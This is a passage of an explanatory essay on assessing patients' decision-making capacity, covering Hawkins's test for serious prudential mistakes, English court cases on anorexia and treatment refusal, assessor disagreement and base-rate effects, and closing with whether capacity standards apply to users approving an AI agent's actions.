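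Hawkins adapted the case of Donna from Halpern's Ms. G. Donna is an artist in her fifties with diabetes. She became depressed after losing a leg a few years ago, but responded well to treatment and went back to enjoying her life. She calmly accepts the amputation of her other leg, but straight after the operation she refuses all treatment except comfort care, even the antibiotics that would prevent an infection. A psychiatrist learns that her husband came to the hospital to tell her he is leaving her for someone else. She passes the standard test, develops an infection and dies. Hawkins thinks her refusal was a serious mistake, because she had close friends, could still do her work despite her disability, and had recovered from depression before.

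Donna's condition is harder to identify, because the psychiatrists Hawkins consulted disagreed about whether she fitted any diagnosis. Hawkins therefore uses the broad word "condition", which could cover people who cannot think or care about their likely future just after receiving life-changing news. If that category caused problems, Hawkins would restrict the test to clear diagnoses. Donna might then keep the right to refuse, in which case the test would fail in one of the two cases Hawkins designed it to solve.

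The judgement is different for many people with long-standing anorexia, whose chances of full recovery are low and who often report a poor quality of life. In *Considering the Welfare Impact of a Choice When Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, Hawkins gives the example of Thomas, who has been ill for twenty years and has gained little from repeated compulsory stays in hospital. Thomas has the same disorder as Terence, but nobody can say with confidence that refusing treatment is a serious mistake for him, though Hawkins does not claim that it is a good choice.

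The chapter also describes Edgar, a man in his seventies who is dying of cancer. He wants above all to go home and avoid intensive care. After a quarrel in which his son implies he is a coward, Edgar agrees on impulse to an operation he will probably not survive. His choice is foolish, but he has no condition that would explain it.

| Patient | Serious mistake now? | Condition that makes such mistakes likelier? | Has capacity for this decision? |
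|---|---|---|---|
| Terence | Yes, because recovery is still likely | Yes, anorexia | No |
| Donna | Yes, because she would probably enjoy life again | Yes, if severe shock counts | No |
| Thomas | Unclear | Yes, anorexia | Yes |
| Edgar | Probably | No | Yes |

The test can also distinguish a young depressed person who refuses antibiotics from a long-term dialysis patient who wants to stop treatment, even though both get the same scores in the standard interview. The depressed patient will probably recover and may then value being alive, whereas the dialysis patient's life is unlikely to improve. Assessing the ability to value distinguishes them only if the depressed patient has no relevant values or cannot use them.

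Hawkins calls the verdicts guesses that illustrate the method. Hawkins suggests that the relevant group might be people diagnosed with anorexia less than a certain number of years ago, but does not give the number, so it is unclear how long a person must have been ill before the answer changes. *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity* has also not settled the wider question of whether people with anorexia can decide about their treatment. According to *Three Sources of Incapacity in Anorexia Nervosa* (2026), medical and legal experts widely believe that they cannot, but this belief still has no sound theoretical basis in the bioethics literature.

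### The case of C

Pickering, Newton-Howes and Young argued in 2022 that the harmfulness of a choice should sometimes count as a reason for finding a person incapable. They call this view externalism because it means capacity can depend on the results of the decision as well as the person's mental abilities. Their main example is *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), an English judgment by Mr Justice MacDonald in the Court of Protection.

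C, who was 50, had taken an overdose that damaged her kidneys, and she would die without dialysis. She had been treated for breast cancer, had money and relationship troubles, and felt she could not have the life she wanted. She feared growing old, having fewer possessions and never getting back her "sparkle". Her father and a friend once persuaded her to accept treatment, but she later refused it again.

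The hospital asked the court to declare her incapable. A psychiatrist who supported the hospital described her thinking as rigid, black-and-white and catastrophic. She was sure, for example, that she would need dialysis permanently, although doctors had told her it would be temporary. Other psychiatric evidence supported her capacity, and her daughters said the refusal fitted her values and the way she had always lived. The judge found that her doctors had not been consistently optimistic about her chances, so her fears were not irrational. He ruled that she had capacity and that the outcome of her decision was irrelevant to whether she had it. She died 15 days after the hearing.

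Pickering and colleagues think that C was incapable, but they argue that a style of thinking can never show incapacity by itself. The climate campaigner Greta Thunberg has described seeing things in black and white, and has devoted her life to warning of a catastrophe, yet she is plainly capable of making that decision. If C thought in a similar way and was incapable, the difference between them must lie in the harm that C's thinking led her to choose. Pickering and colleagues also require that an unusual way of thinking explain the choice, because if harm alone were enough, doctors could overrule any decision they disliked.

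The comparison does show that black-and-white thinking proves little. But the judge asked the more specific question of whether C could use what her doctors told her, and he concluded that she could. Pickering and colleagues make a better point when they say that he was not as indifferent to outcomes as he claimed. He considered the uncertain benefits of dialysis when deciding that her fears were reasonable. Even so, checking a fear against the medical evidence is different from judging that someone has chosen badly.

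Hawkins objects that Pickering and colleagues' view has the same fault as a test for serious mistakes alone, because any appeal to harm will restrict people's freedom too much unless it has a justified limit. This is a little unfair, because their view is limited to harm that unusual thinking explains. But that limit is loose, since plenty of stubborn or devout people think rigidly, and some of them make dangerous choices as a result. Hawkins's test instead requires evidence that a particular condition leads to mistakes.

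Hawkins's test might well have left the decision with C. Her prognosis was uncertain and the people who knew her best thought her refusal was in character, so several assessors would probably have struggled to agree that she was making a serious mistake. Someone would also have had to show that people in her position, soon after a suicide attempt, make such mistakes unusually often. If that were true, and if her doctors had been sure her kidneys would recover, her case would have looked more like Donna's.

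### How harm already enters an assessment

Doctors already take harm into account. A dangerous choice often prompts the assessment, and many clinicians then use a sliding scale, on which a patient needs more of the usual abilities when more is at stake. Hawkins points out that the finding must still rest on those abilities, whereas under Hawkins's own test the harm is part of the reason for the finding. *Against Over-Protectionism* (2022), a commentary on Pickering and colleagues, takes the more cautious position that riskier decisions require clearer evidence of capacity but not stricter criteria. On that view, C's assessor would have had to be surer that C could weigh the information, but C would not have had to weigh it any better.

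The law in England and Wales may leave a little room to consider harm when assessing capacity. The Mental Capacity Act forbids treating people as unable to decide "merely" because their decision is unwise. According to a review of *A Clinician's Brief Guide to the Mental Capacity Act*, this wording could allow the consequences to be one consideration among others, but never the only one. Raising the threshold for capacity because a decision would do more harm would, according to the same review, be contrary to the spirit of the Act. The judge in C's case did not allow the consequences to count even as one consideration among others.

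### Whose idea of a mistake

Hawkins admits that the test breaks the rule of value neutrality as usually stated, but argues that it respects the reasons for the rule. One reason is to stop doctors from imposing values that do not serve the patient, and the test guards against this by measuring welfare from the patient's own point of view. The other is to protect the freedom to make mistakes, which everybody without a relevant condition would keep under the test. Hawkins also thinks critics who call the test paternalistic assume what they need to prove, because overriding someone for their own good is objectionable only if they are competent, and the dispute is about who is competent.

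That reply is logically sound but does not remove the worry. Terence has the right to refuse under the existing definition, and Hawkins would take it away partly because of what he chose. This has to be justified by the claim that he cannot look after his own interests, not just by calling him incompetent, and Hawkins infers that inability from his choice and his diagnosis.

Doctors may also confuse the patient's good with the goals of medicine, such as prolonging life. Hawkins calls this error "medical welfarism" and intends the three elements to prevent it. But that protection can easily be lost when somebody else adopts the idea. Hass uses Hawkins's definition of a serious prudential mistake but makes preserving life the default. Hass therefore treats the commitment to preserve life as itself an initial reason to think that the patient with lifelong depression is making a mistake by refusing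 cancer treatment. Hawkins has no such default, so the patient decides whenever the assessors cannot agree. The same definition could therefore lead Hawkins and Hass to opposite verdicts in an unclear case.

Commentators on Pickering and colleagues doubted that assessors could identify harmful choices. Schantz and Fox, in *The Nature of Harm*, point out that philosophers still understand harm very incompletely after fifty years of debate. Johal, Finnerty and Parsons (2022), in *"Harmful" Choices and Subjectivity*, oppose the externalist approach because harm is so subjective. Hawkins's test is less exposed to this problem, because on most theories a life of little but pain is bad and one full of things the person loves is good. Theories differ more about people who rank faith, achievement or appearance above happiness. C was arguably one of these people, and so is Terence.

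### The true self again

Toomey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *The True Self and Decision-Making Capacity*, interpret Hawkins's cases in terms of authenticity. In their view, people think that Terence and Donna should not have the final say because neither is choosing as their true self. To test how much this idea matters to the public, Toomey and colleagues had earlier given Americans a story about a character with serious cognitive decline who requests or refuses treatment. Most participants would have followed the character's wishes, although a standard assessment would probably find the character incapable. They tended to support the decision when they thought the character was still their true self.

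Hawkins treats the four abilities as necessary, but these participants did not seem to. Toomey and colleagues suggest that a simpler theory might respect every decision that expresses the true self, whatever the person's cognitive abilities, and they ask why Hawkins considers such things only for people above the cognitive threshold. They accept that the public may be wrong. In *Prudence, Preferences, and Power* (2024), published in the same journal issue, Navin and Wasserman raise the broader question of how relevant capacity is to medical decisions.

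Their interpretation probably explains many people's reactions to Donna, but it does not fit Hawkins's test, in which assessors ask how a future would go for the person, not which values are really theirs. If a man has been gloomy and solitary all his life, refusing treatment may be entirely in character, yet he may still be giving up years he would have found worthwhile. Toomey and colleagues allow that a prudential mistake may differ from a mistake about the true self. Keeping the two apart is an advantage because Hawkins's assessors do not have to determine which values are really the person's, which Ahlin thought no observer could do.

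### Evidence about other people

Requiring a diagnosed condition means using facts about a group to take a decision away from one person. Hawkins replies that the diagnosis is never enough alone and affects only that decision, so Terence can still make his other choices. The diagnosis is meant to show that a bad choice is more than ordinary foolishness.

How strongly a diagnosis suggests that the condition caused a mistake depends on how much more often people with the condition make such mistakes. Suppose that 30 in 100 people with a certain disorder would make a serious mistake when facing a particular choice, compared with 5 in 100 people without it. On the simplest assumptions, 25 of those 30 people make the mistake because of the disorder, and the other five would have made it anyway. Under the test, all 30 lose the right to make the decision, so one in six of them loses the freedom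 that Edgar keeps without the disorder having caused the mistake. If the figures were 8 and 5, this would happen to five of the eight. Hawkins requires only that mistakes be more common than usual, which is true in both cases. A fair version of the test would have to require a large difference, or direct evidence that the condition had affected this patient's decision. In Donna's case, a doctor could look for that evidence by asking whether she can imagine the next year at all.

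The group figures would also be hard to obtain. Hawkins warns against counting every death from anorexia as a mistake, because that would assume the conclusion. Instead, researchers could follow patients for years and record the quality of life of those who recover and those who do not. If those who recover have good lives, that would support the verdict on Terence. But they may differ from the patients who refuse treatment, and researchers cannot observe what life would have been like for those who refused and died.

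### Predicting a life

An assessor must also predict how satisfied a particular patient would be with a life they have not lived. Hawkins accepts that this will often be extremely hard. When assessors cannot make the prediction with confidence, they have no good evidence of a mistake, and the patient decides. Uncertainty therefore reduces the number of cases in which assessors can use the test, but it does not make the test unfair, provided that they recognize when they are uncertain.

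Assessors are probably no better than anyone else at judging how a change will feel. Having several assessors helps if their errors differ, but not if they share an assumption about life with a disability. A medical prognosis is not always a safe guide either. According to *Terminal anorexia treatment refusal and decision making capacity*, the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia gives a false sense of certainty about the course of the illness. The clinicians who expected Elwyn to die were wrong. If doctors made the same error about Thomas, the test would let him give up a life that he might have come to value. Part of the evidence that Donna would recover is that she did so after her first amputation, but she may have had her husband's support then.

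### Choosing for someone else's sake

People often accept a worse outcome for themselves for reasons unrelated to their own welfare. A father may choose a less effective treatment to save money for his child's education, and a Jehovah's Witness may refuse blood to obey God. Hawkins suggests that assessors should have to rule out such motives before they count the harm of a choice against a patient's capacity. A religious or self-sacrificing patient would then keep the right to decide.

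This reply is hard to combine with the one in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, which says that only people who can look after their own interests are free to give them up. Suppose Donna had said that she was refusing antibiotics so that her sister would not have to care for her. She could probably refuse if assessors must rule out self-sacrifice, since they have no obvious way to show that she does not mean it, but not if she must first be able to look after her own interests. Assessors would meet this problem regularly, because severely depressed patients sometimes say that their family would be better off without them. In Donna's case, they could at least ask her sister whether that was true.

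## How clinicians and courts judge emotion and values in practice

Clinicians and judges already consider what people feel and care about when they assess capacity. In England and Wales, they do this mostly when deciding whether a person can "use or weigh" information. Nobody assesses patients with Hawkins's test yet, and the standard instruments do not score the ability to value.

### The "use or weigh" test

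Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity only if they cannot do at least one of four things: understand the information relevant to the decision, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. An impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain must also cause this inability, though it need not be a diagnosed illness. The Supreme Court has ruled that assessors must first ask whether the person can make the decision, and look for an impairment only if they cannot. Several other countries, including Ireland and Singapore, have similar laws.

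The ability to use or weigh information is the hardest of the four to define. Gollop (2020), in *Mental capacity and medical treatment*, quotes a judge who described it as taking part in the decision, seeing the parts of the argument and relating them to each other. Kim, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Broad concepts and messy realities*, trace the idea to law reform proposals of the 1990s. In 1995 the Law Commission was concerned about people who can absorb information but whose condition leads them to a decision unconnected to it. Two years later the government gave delusions and compulsions as examples. A compulsion is not a false belief, so the test was meant to cover more than factual mistakes. But the official code of practice does not explain in detail what an inability to use or weigh information looks like, and assessors have had to work it out for themselves.

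### What judges said in 131 cases

Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2021), in *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, studied how courts applied the Act. They screened 433 published judgments from the Court of Protection, which specializes in these cases, and from appeals against its decisions. They found 131 that explained why someone did or did not have capacity. The most common condition was dementia, followed by intellectual disability and psychosis. They sorted 1,416 passages of explanation by the ability the judge or expert witness was describing.

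| Ability | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To appreciate, or apply information to oneself | 585 | 41% |
| To grasp information or concepts | 284 | 20% |
| To reason | 213 | 15% |
| To remember | 192 | 14% |
| To imagine or think abstractly | 113 | 8% |
| To value or care | 60 | 4% |
| To give coherent reasons | 58 | 4% |
| To express a stable preference | 34 | 2% |
| To think the decision through without acting on impulse | 24 | 2% |

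The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some passages described more than one ability.

The ability to value or care is close to the criterion that Harcarik and colleagues propose. People can lack this ability because of apathy or overwhelming emotion. In one case, a woman's compulsion to avoid calories had become "the card that trumps all others". When judges and witnesses linked the ability to a criterion in the Act, they chose "use or weigh" 91 percent of the time.

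English courts therefore accept an inability to value as a reason for finding someone incapable, though they seldom give it. It was more common in the five cases involving an eating disorder, where it accounted for 28 percent of the passages. It did not appear in the eight cases involving a mood disorder, which is surprising because critics of the standard tests have written so much about depressed patients who do not care whether they recover. Nearly half of the passages about appreciation in those eight cases concerned delusions or false memories. Perhaps the usual criteria already identify most of the depressed people who reach court, or perhaps nobody in court recognizes indifference as a separate problem.

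The results also depend on who designed the categories and who sorted the passages. Kim, who had proposed the ability to value in 2016, helped design the categories. When Kim and Kane independently sorted the same sample, they agreed well but not perfectly (kappa 0.63). Researchers without Kim's interest in the subject might have put some of the 60 passages under reasoning or appreciation.

In 42 percent of the passages, nobody connected the explanation to any criterion in the Act. Kim and colleagues recommend that an assessor who finds a person unable to use or weigh information say which ability is missing. This would help patients as well as courts, because a patient can produce evidence against the claim that she no longer cares about her health but would find it hard to answer a bare statement that she cannot weigh information.

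### AB and the refusal of tube feeding

AB was 28 and had had anorexia since she was 13. She weighed just under 26 kilograms and had been in hospital 11 times. The only treatment left was tube feeding, which would take at least six months and require restraint and sedation. It could have killed her, and neither she nor her doctors thought it was in her interests. 39 Essex Chambers' *Northamptonshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust v AB* (2020) explains that Mrs Justice Roberts had to decide only whether AB had the capacity to refuse tube feeding.

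AB had a strong case. The hospital trust accepted that she understood the risks, knew she would die without feeding, and could make decisions about everything except nutrition. She could also instruct her own lawyers. She told the court that her illness was a bullying voice, but that "the voice making this particular decision is mine". Her reasons were the trauma of earlier treatment and the tiny chance that more treatment would work, not a wish to be thin.

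The judge called these reasons sound but found that AB lacked capacity. In the judge's view, an irrational fear of gaining weight had impaired AB's ability to make any decision about food, calories or weight. The clearest sign was that AB did not want to die but could not bring herself to do what would keep her alive. AB died a week after the judgment, before she could appeal.

This reasoning is persuasive about eating but much less so about tube feeding. A person without anorexia who had been through the same treatment, and had the same small chance of benefiting from more, might well refuse it and still want to live. Wildman and Christie (2020), in *I have reached a clear conclusion that AB lacks capacity to decide*, argue that AB was choosing between a possibly shorter life at home and a possibly longer one under restraint, and they saw no evidence that she was unable to make that choice.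 They rely on a 2017 article by Emma Cave and Jacinta Tan, who held that a patient may be unable to decide about nutrition but still able to decide that treatment is no longer worthwhile. Tan had started the debate about pathological values, but evidently did not think that such values invalidate every decision a patient makes about the illness.

AB's doctors saw no prospect of recovery, so her decision could be described as one about palliative care. The judge could answer that she needed a tube only because she could not eat, and that this description treats the effect of her disorder as fixed, like an inoperable tumour. That would be a good answer only if someone had expected to change that effect.

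Gollop, a barrister who worked on the case, reports that the High Court had considered similar facts five times since 2012 and found every patient incapable. The same expert gave evidence in all five cases, and in one of them said that anyone with severe anorexia would lack the capacity to make such a decision. The judge in that case acknowledged that a patient might face a "Catch 22", because deciding not to eat would itself prove that she could not decide.

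*Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (Glover, 2024) defends the courts' approach. Glover, a psychiatrist who often gives evidence in these cases, thinks that severe, active anorexia almost always removes the capacity to decide about nutrition, even in patients who speak about it with great insight. Such a patient may manage her money and relationships well but be unable to choose a chocolate bar over an apple when her life depends on it.

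Glover may be right about the most severely ill patients. The Dutch psychiatrists who assessed women with anorexia individually found that many of the thinnest had full capacity, but those women were less ill than AB, whose body mass index was 9.7, and most were accepting treatment. The findings still suggest that an expert's general view of the disorder is a poor substitute for evidence about how a particular patient reached her decision.

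A disorder may also be only part of the explanation. In the Court of Protection's *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia* (2025), a severely malnourished woman repeatedly said she wanted to live but refused the calories she needed. Doctors had diagnosed her with autism and pathological demand avoidance, an extreme resistance to ordinary demands. The judge attributed her refusal to anorexia combined with pathological demand avoidance. An assessor who looked only for a preference for thinness would have missed much of the problem.

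The ruling meant that the judge made the decision instead of AB, but it did not affect her treatment, because her doctors did not want to feed her by tube. Gollop advises hospitals to tell patients with anorexia, as soon as they turn 18, that they can refuse treatment in advance or appoint someone to decide for them. A patient needs capacity to do either, so this works only if she acts before a court or doctor would find that she lacks it.

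### Sudiksha and the prognosis she did not accept

Three years later, the same judge had to decide whether Sudiksha Thirumalesh had capacity. She was 19 and had an incurable mitochondrial disease. She had spent about a year in intensive care, on a ventilator and receiving regular dialysis. Her doctors believed she was dying and proposed to stop dialysis and give palliative care. Sudiksha thought long COVID had damaged her breathing and that an experimental treatment abroad might help, though she accepted that her chance of some recovery was no better than 50 percent.

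Two psychiatrists found no mental illness in Sudiksha, and both eventually concluded that she had capacity. In August 2023 the judge disagreed, ruling that Sudiksha could not use or weigh what her doctors had told her because she did not believe it. Sudiksha died the following month, and her parents appealed.

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, written by a lawyer who represented the charity Mind in the appeal, explains how the mistake arose. Since 2007, judges had followed a ruling that nobody can understand, use or weigh information that they do not believe. That ruling relied on a 1997 judgment in which the court had said only that disbelief may show that a person cannot decide. In July 2024 the Court of Appeal returned to the 1997 position. It also found that the judge had not properly explained why she rejected the psychiatrists' shared opinion. The appeal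 judges set the finding aside without reassessing Sudiksha under the correct test, and the presumption of capacity then applied.

This makes English law more lenient than a strict appreciation test. Sudiksha did not accept that she was dying, so an assessor who only checked whether she believed her prognosis would have found that she lacked capacity. Under the 2024 ruling, the assessor has to ask why she rejects the prognosis and whether she can still take it into account.

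*Wish to die trying to live*, the 2025 commentary on the case, argues that beliefs about a prognosis are partly chosen. It cites the judge's description of Sudiksha as refusing to contemplate her prognosis, which suggests she could have believed it. But the judge's choice of words is weak evidence for this. Halpern's patients may also seem to refuse to consider a better future, but Halpern thinks they are unable to.

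The commentary makes a better argument from the fact that Sudiksha's family shared her beliefs. If the beliefs showed incapacity, anyone in her position who held them would lack capacity too, yet nobody had reason to think her parents had an impairment of the mind. A whole family can be wrong, but when parents share a patient's hope, that hope is more likely to come from love and loyalty than from a disorder.

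A finding of capacity would not have given Sudiksha everything she wanted, because patients with capacity can refuse any treatment but cannot insist on receiving one. The commentary concludes that her doctors might in principle have been entitled to stop the dialysis, but would have found it very hard to do so without her agreement.

In 2025 the Court of Protection extended the ruling to insight. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures*, the judge in *CT v London Borough of Lambeth* held that assessors cannot conclude that a person lacks capacity simply because the person lacks insight. This could affect many cases, because 239 of the passages that Kane and colleagues collected were about insight.

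AB and Sudiksha both knew what their doctors had told them, but the judge found that neither could weigh it. In Sudiksha's case, the Court of Appeal stressed that she had no mental illness and that her family supported her. AB did have a mental illness, anorexia. Treating the two women differently is reasonable if anorexia had distorted AB's thinking about tube feeding, but her diagnosis does not show that it had.

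### How often assessors disagree

Kane and colleagues describe their earlier study of 40 disputes about capacity in the Court of Protection. Experts or other professionals disagreed with each other in 15 of them, and in four more the judge disagreed with all the experts. These were contested cases, so disagreement is probably less common in everyday practice.

Experienced psychiatrists disagree even when they see the same interview. Five of them watched 555 recorded interviews with people who had Alzheimer's disease, about their capacity to appoint someone to make research decisions, to join a hypothetical drug trial, and to join a hypothetical trial of brain surgery. Kappa for pairs of psychiatrists ranged from 0.17, only slightly better than chance, to 0.64, and for the whole group it was between 0.40 and 0.45. Some psychiatrists were stricter than others, and individual psychiatrists were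 only moderately consistent with their own earlier verdicts. *Performing capacity evaluations* describes a smaller study in which five physicians watched recorded assessments and agreed no more often than chance would predict.

A scored interview such as the MacCAT-T should reduce this variation, but the assessor still has to decide what the scores mean for the patient's right to choose. In the Dutch anorexia study, the interview result often differed from the psychiatrists' judgment.

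Some interviews also need new questions for each study. *Capacity to Consent to Clinical Research* warns that evidence that one version is reliable may not apply to a version someone else wrote. Researchers have mostly checked the validity of such instruments by comparing the results with people's judgements of capacity, so an instrument that matches those judgements well may reproduce their errors.

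These studies measured agreement about capacity as a whole. Assessors may agree even less about whether a patient has lost access to her values. They can compare what she says about the risk of a stroke with the figure in the consent form, but they have no similar standard for how much she ought to care about that risk.

### The assessor's own values

Disagreement is more troubling if it depends on the assessor's own values. Researchers surveyed physicians about their values and asked whether they would apply a stricter standard of capacity when an intervention was riskier. Those who cared relatively more about achievement, control over resources, saving face and not upsetting other people were more likely to raise the standard. Those who cared more about pleasure, obeying rules and everyone's welfare were more likely to apply the same standard whatever the consequences. About a quarter of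 the physicians did not recognize that their values affected their assessments.

The survey does not show that these differences change whether doctors judge real patients to have capacity. A doctor's views on risk may also come from a considered position on the sliding scale, which many ethicists defend. But a patient could fairly complain if her right to refuse surgery depends on how much the doctor on duty worries about losing face.

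An assessor must also decide whether to believe what the patient says about her own thinking. In *The relationship between capacity and credibility*, Reed-Berendt and Ganguli-Mitra (2025) argue that every capacity assessment is partly a judgement of credibility, and that stereotypes about mental illness, disability, race and gender can influence it. They discuss Anna, a 46-year-old woman with diabetes and a mild learning disability, who wanted to leave a care home and wrote a plan for the support she would need. A psychiatrist found that she could not weigh the relevant information because of her "extreme egocentricity and rigidity".

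Reed-Berendt and Ganguli-Mitra think the psychiatrist dismissed Anna's knowledge of her own needs. But the psychiatrist also said that nobody could provide the care she had planned. If that was true, and Anna could not accept it after people explained it to her, the finding did not depend only on her manner. Still, people without a disability can also be rigid and self-centred, and nobody assesses their capacity to live at home. The assessor also decides which information is relevant, as AB found.

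### A form for values or a longer conversation

One way to make these judgements more consistent is to make values an explicit part of the assessment, as the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences does. Its guidance divides capacity into four abilities. Patients must be able to grasp the relevant information in outline and attach personal significance to the situation and the options. They must also be able to form a decision from the information and their own experience, motives and values, and to communicate and defend it. Doctors can record the assessment on a form called U-Doc.

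Under this guidance, a doctor must consider what the options mean to the patient. Rudnick's patient, who accepted that treatment might help but did not care, would probably struggle to meet the requirement to attach personal significance to the options, while AB would have met it easily. The guidance therefore helps doctors notice indifference, but it is less useful when a patient cares intensely about something and the doctor suspects a disorder is the reason.

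The value of a form also depends on the skill of the person filling it in. Poppe, Elger and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia* that physicians are often poorly trained in evaluating capacity. Their study used interviews with physicians that researchers had first conducted to test an assessment instrument.

Hermann and colleagues doubt that fixed criteria can deal with emotion, and think case-by-case judgement works better. The same fear can make one patient think carefully about an operation and stop another from thinking about it at all, so a rule about how much fear is too much would often give the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues similarly conclude from their review that no single working definition may be able to cover the role of emotions and values. They therefore see the breadth of the English test as an advantage, as long as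 assessors explain how they have applied it.

Spain legalized euthanasia in 2021 and requires the patient to have capacity. In *The role of the ethics expert in Spanish legislation on euthanasia*, Ramos-Pozón (2025) argues that when people request euthanasia because of a mental illness, the MacCAT-T does not explore what leads them to ask. Ramos-Pozón recommends also interviewing these patients about their life story, beliefs and feelings. Assessors would start by assuming that the patient's beliefs are coherent and true, and look for an interpretation that makes sense of them. Ramos-Pozón also wants ethics experts on the commissions that review requests.

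A long conversation seems the least an assessor can offer someone who is asking to die. But Ramos-Pozón gives no evidence that two assessors who heard the same life story would agree on whether the person has capacity, and a sympathetic assessor can interpret almost any choice as consistent with the person's life. The assessor also cannot correct a mistaken finding of capacity after the person has died.

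A form can leave room for individual judgement if it specifies what the assessor must record and leaves the conclusion to them. It could require the assessor to name the emotion or value in question, say what it prevented the patient from doing, and quote the patient as evidence. AB's assessors would then have had to point to something in her thinking about tube feeding, and a colleague could have checked whether it supported their conclusion.

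### How an accurate test can mostly identify the wrong people

Even a fairly accurate test of emotion or values could do more harm than good if doctors gave it to everybody. Suppose 1,000 people have passed the interview for the four standard abilities, but 5 percent of them lack capacity. A new test identifies 80 percent of the people who lack capacity (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of those who have it (its specificity). These figures are invented, but that accuracy would be impressive for a test of this kind.

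Fifty of the 1,000 people lack capacity, and the test identifies 40 of them. It also wrongly flags 95 (10 percent) of the 950 people who have capacity. The result is very different in a group where 40 percent lack capacity.

| | Everyone who passes the four abilities | A group at higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lack capacity | 50 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 320 |
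| Missed | 10 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 95 | 60 |
| Total flagged | 135 | 380 |
| Share of flagged people who have capacity | 70% | 16% |

If doctors tested everyone, 70 percent of the people who lost the right to decide would have been able to decide. This is a strong argument against adding a universal criterion for emotion or values. It supports Harcarik and colleagues' advice to examine the ability to value only when some dysfunction seems to be influencing the decision, and it is a further reason to require a relevant condition, as Hawkins does.

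A second assessment would help if the two assessors make different mistakes. Suppose a second assessor, working independently and with the same accuracy, retests the 135 people who failed the first assessment. About 32 of those who lack capacity and nine or ten of those who have it will fail again. The share of incapacity findings that are wrong falls from 70 to 23 percent, though the number of people missed rises from 10 to 18. It is therefore much safer to treat the first result only as a reason to look more closely than to act on it. The benefit of a second assessment would be much smaller if both assessors shared an assumption, such as that nobody in their right mind refuses antibiotics.

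Restricting the test also makes it less fair. In the higher-risk group, 60 people with capacity lose the right to decide, while people outside the group do not face this risk. If a diagnosis determines who belongs to the group, everyone who wrongly loses this right will have a mental illness. This does not strictly break the rule that a diagnosis alone never shows incapacity, since each person must also fail the test. It would be fairer to choose whom to test by looking for signs in the decision itself, such as a sudden loss of interest in everything the patient used to care about, though people with a diagnosis would probably show these signs more often.

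The example also assumes that someone knows who truly lacks capacity. There is no agreed way to tell in the cases the critics describe, so researchers cannot yet measure the sensitivity or specificity of any test of values. For the same reason, nobody has met Appelbaum's demand for proof that assessors can test for emotional capacity. It is also unknown how many people who pass a test of the four abilities are really unable to decide. If the figure is 1 percent instead of 5, the same test would wrongly flag 99 people to find eight.

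### The objection to capacity tests as such

In *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities argued that states should not take away people's legal power to decide because of a supposed lack of mental capacity, even if the tests improved. It objected that states apply functional tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the tests rest on the assumption that one person can accurately judge what goes on in another's mind. The committee wanted people to have support in making their own decisions instead of substitute decision-makers. If nobody can find out what a person wants even after serious efforts, the committee said, others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences.

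The poor agreement between psychiatrists supports the committee's doubts about accuracy. English law also gives some support to the charge of discrimination. As Reed-Berendt and Ganguli-Mitra point out, only people with a diagnosed or suspected impairment have their capacity questioned. Wildman and Christie quote Daniel Wang, who argued that an earlier English ruling on anorexia was incompatible with the UN disability convention. In Wang's view, the ruling denied patients, because of a diagnosis alone, the right to weigh the quality of their lives against their length.

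Legislators could answer the charge of discrimination by dropping the requirement for an impairment, so that the same test applied to everybody. That would be more equal but not obviously better, because assessors could then question the capacity of anyone who held a stubborn belief about a prognosis, including Sudiksha's parents if they fell ill.

Kane and colleagues reply that critics who want to abandon mental capacity have not yet proposed a replacement that serves all the same ethical, legal and social purposes. The committee did propose supported decision-making, but support does not always produce a decision that others can follow. AB wanted to live and could not bear to gain weight. Anyone trying to follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences would have had to decide which of these expressed her will, which is the same kind of judgement that the committee did not want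 assessors to make.

Support and assessment also conflict less than the objection suggests. Kim and colleagues argue that knowing precisely what a person finds difficult shows what help to offer. Someone with a learning disability may understand that they could move to a new home but be unable to imagine living there, and a visit or trial stay might enable them to decide. A doctor should try this kind of help before finding anyone incapable.

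Support takes time, however, and the young depressed patient with a blood infection has only a few days. If the patient still refuses antibiotics after every reasonable effort to help, the doctor must either accept the refusal and let the patient die, or override it. If doctors were not allowed to ask whether the patient is able to decide, they could justify overriding the refusal only on grounds that could apply equally to the dialysis patient, whose refusal almost everyone would respect.

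## Which standard fits a person who authorizes an AI agent's actions

More and more people now decide whether to approve actions that software proposes, much as patients decide about treatments that a doctor proposes. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks through accounts a person has connected to it, often pausing for approval before an important step. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of a September launch announcement, describes personal agents called Dots that work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Dots can send email and spend money. OpenAI published *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* when it opened them to more subscribers in December 2026. In one of its examples, the agent finds that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that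 Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords.

The same tap on a screen can approve an AI agent's refund request, where a mistake does little harm, or a transfer of someone's life savings. No published work seems to use the tests of capacity to judge such approvals. The closest, *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025), uses the four-abilities model to describe what people need to stay autonomous when machine-learning systems take part in decisions, and mentions in passing that other writers would add emotions, values and authenticity. Sim, Quek and Foong (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, studied the reverse situation, in which an AI agent speaks for a person who has lost capacity. The clinical authors did not write about AI, so what follows extends their arguments to the approval of an AI agent's actions.

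Capacity applies to one decision at a time, but it can be hard to say what a user of an agent has decided. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that someone who gives an agent £100 a month to spend has not specifically authorized any single payment. If they set that limit while well and the agent spends the money while they are in a depressive episode, it is unclear which moment an assessor should examine. The problem is smaller when the person approves a particular action.

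### What European law expects of an overseer

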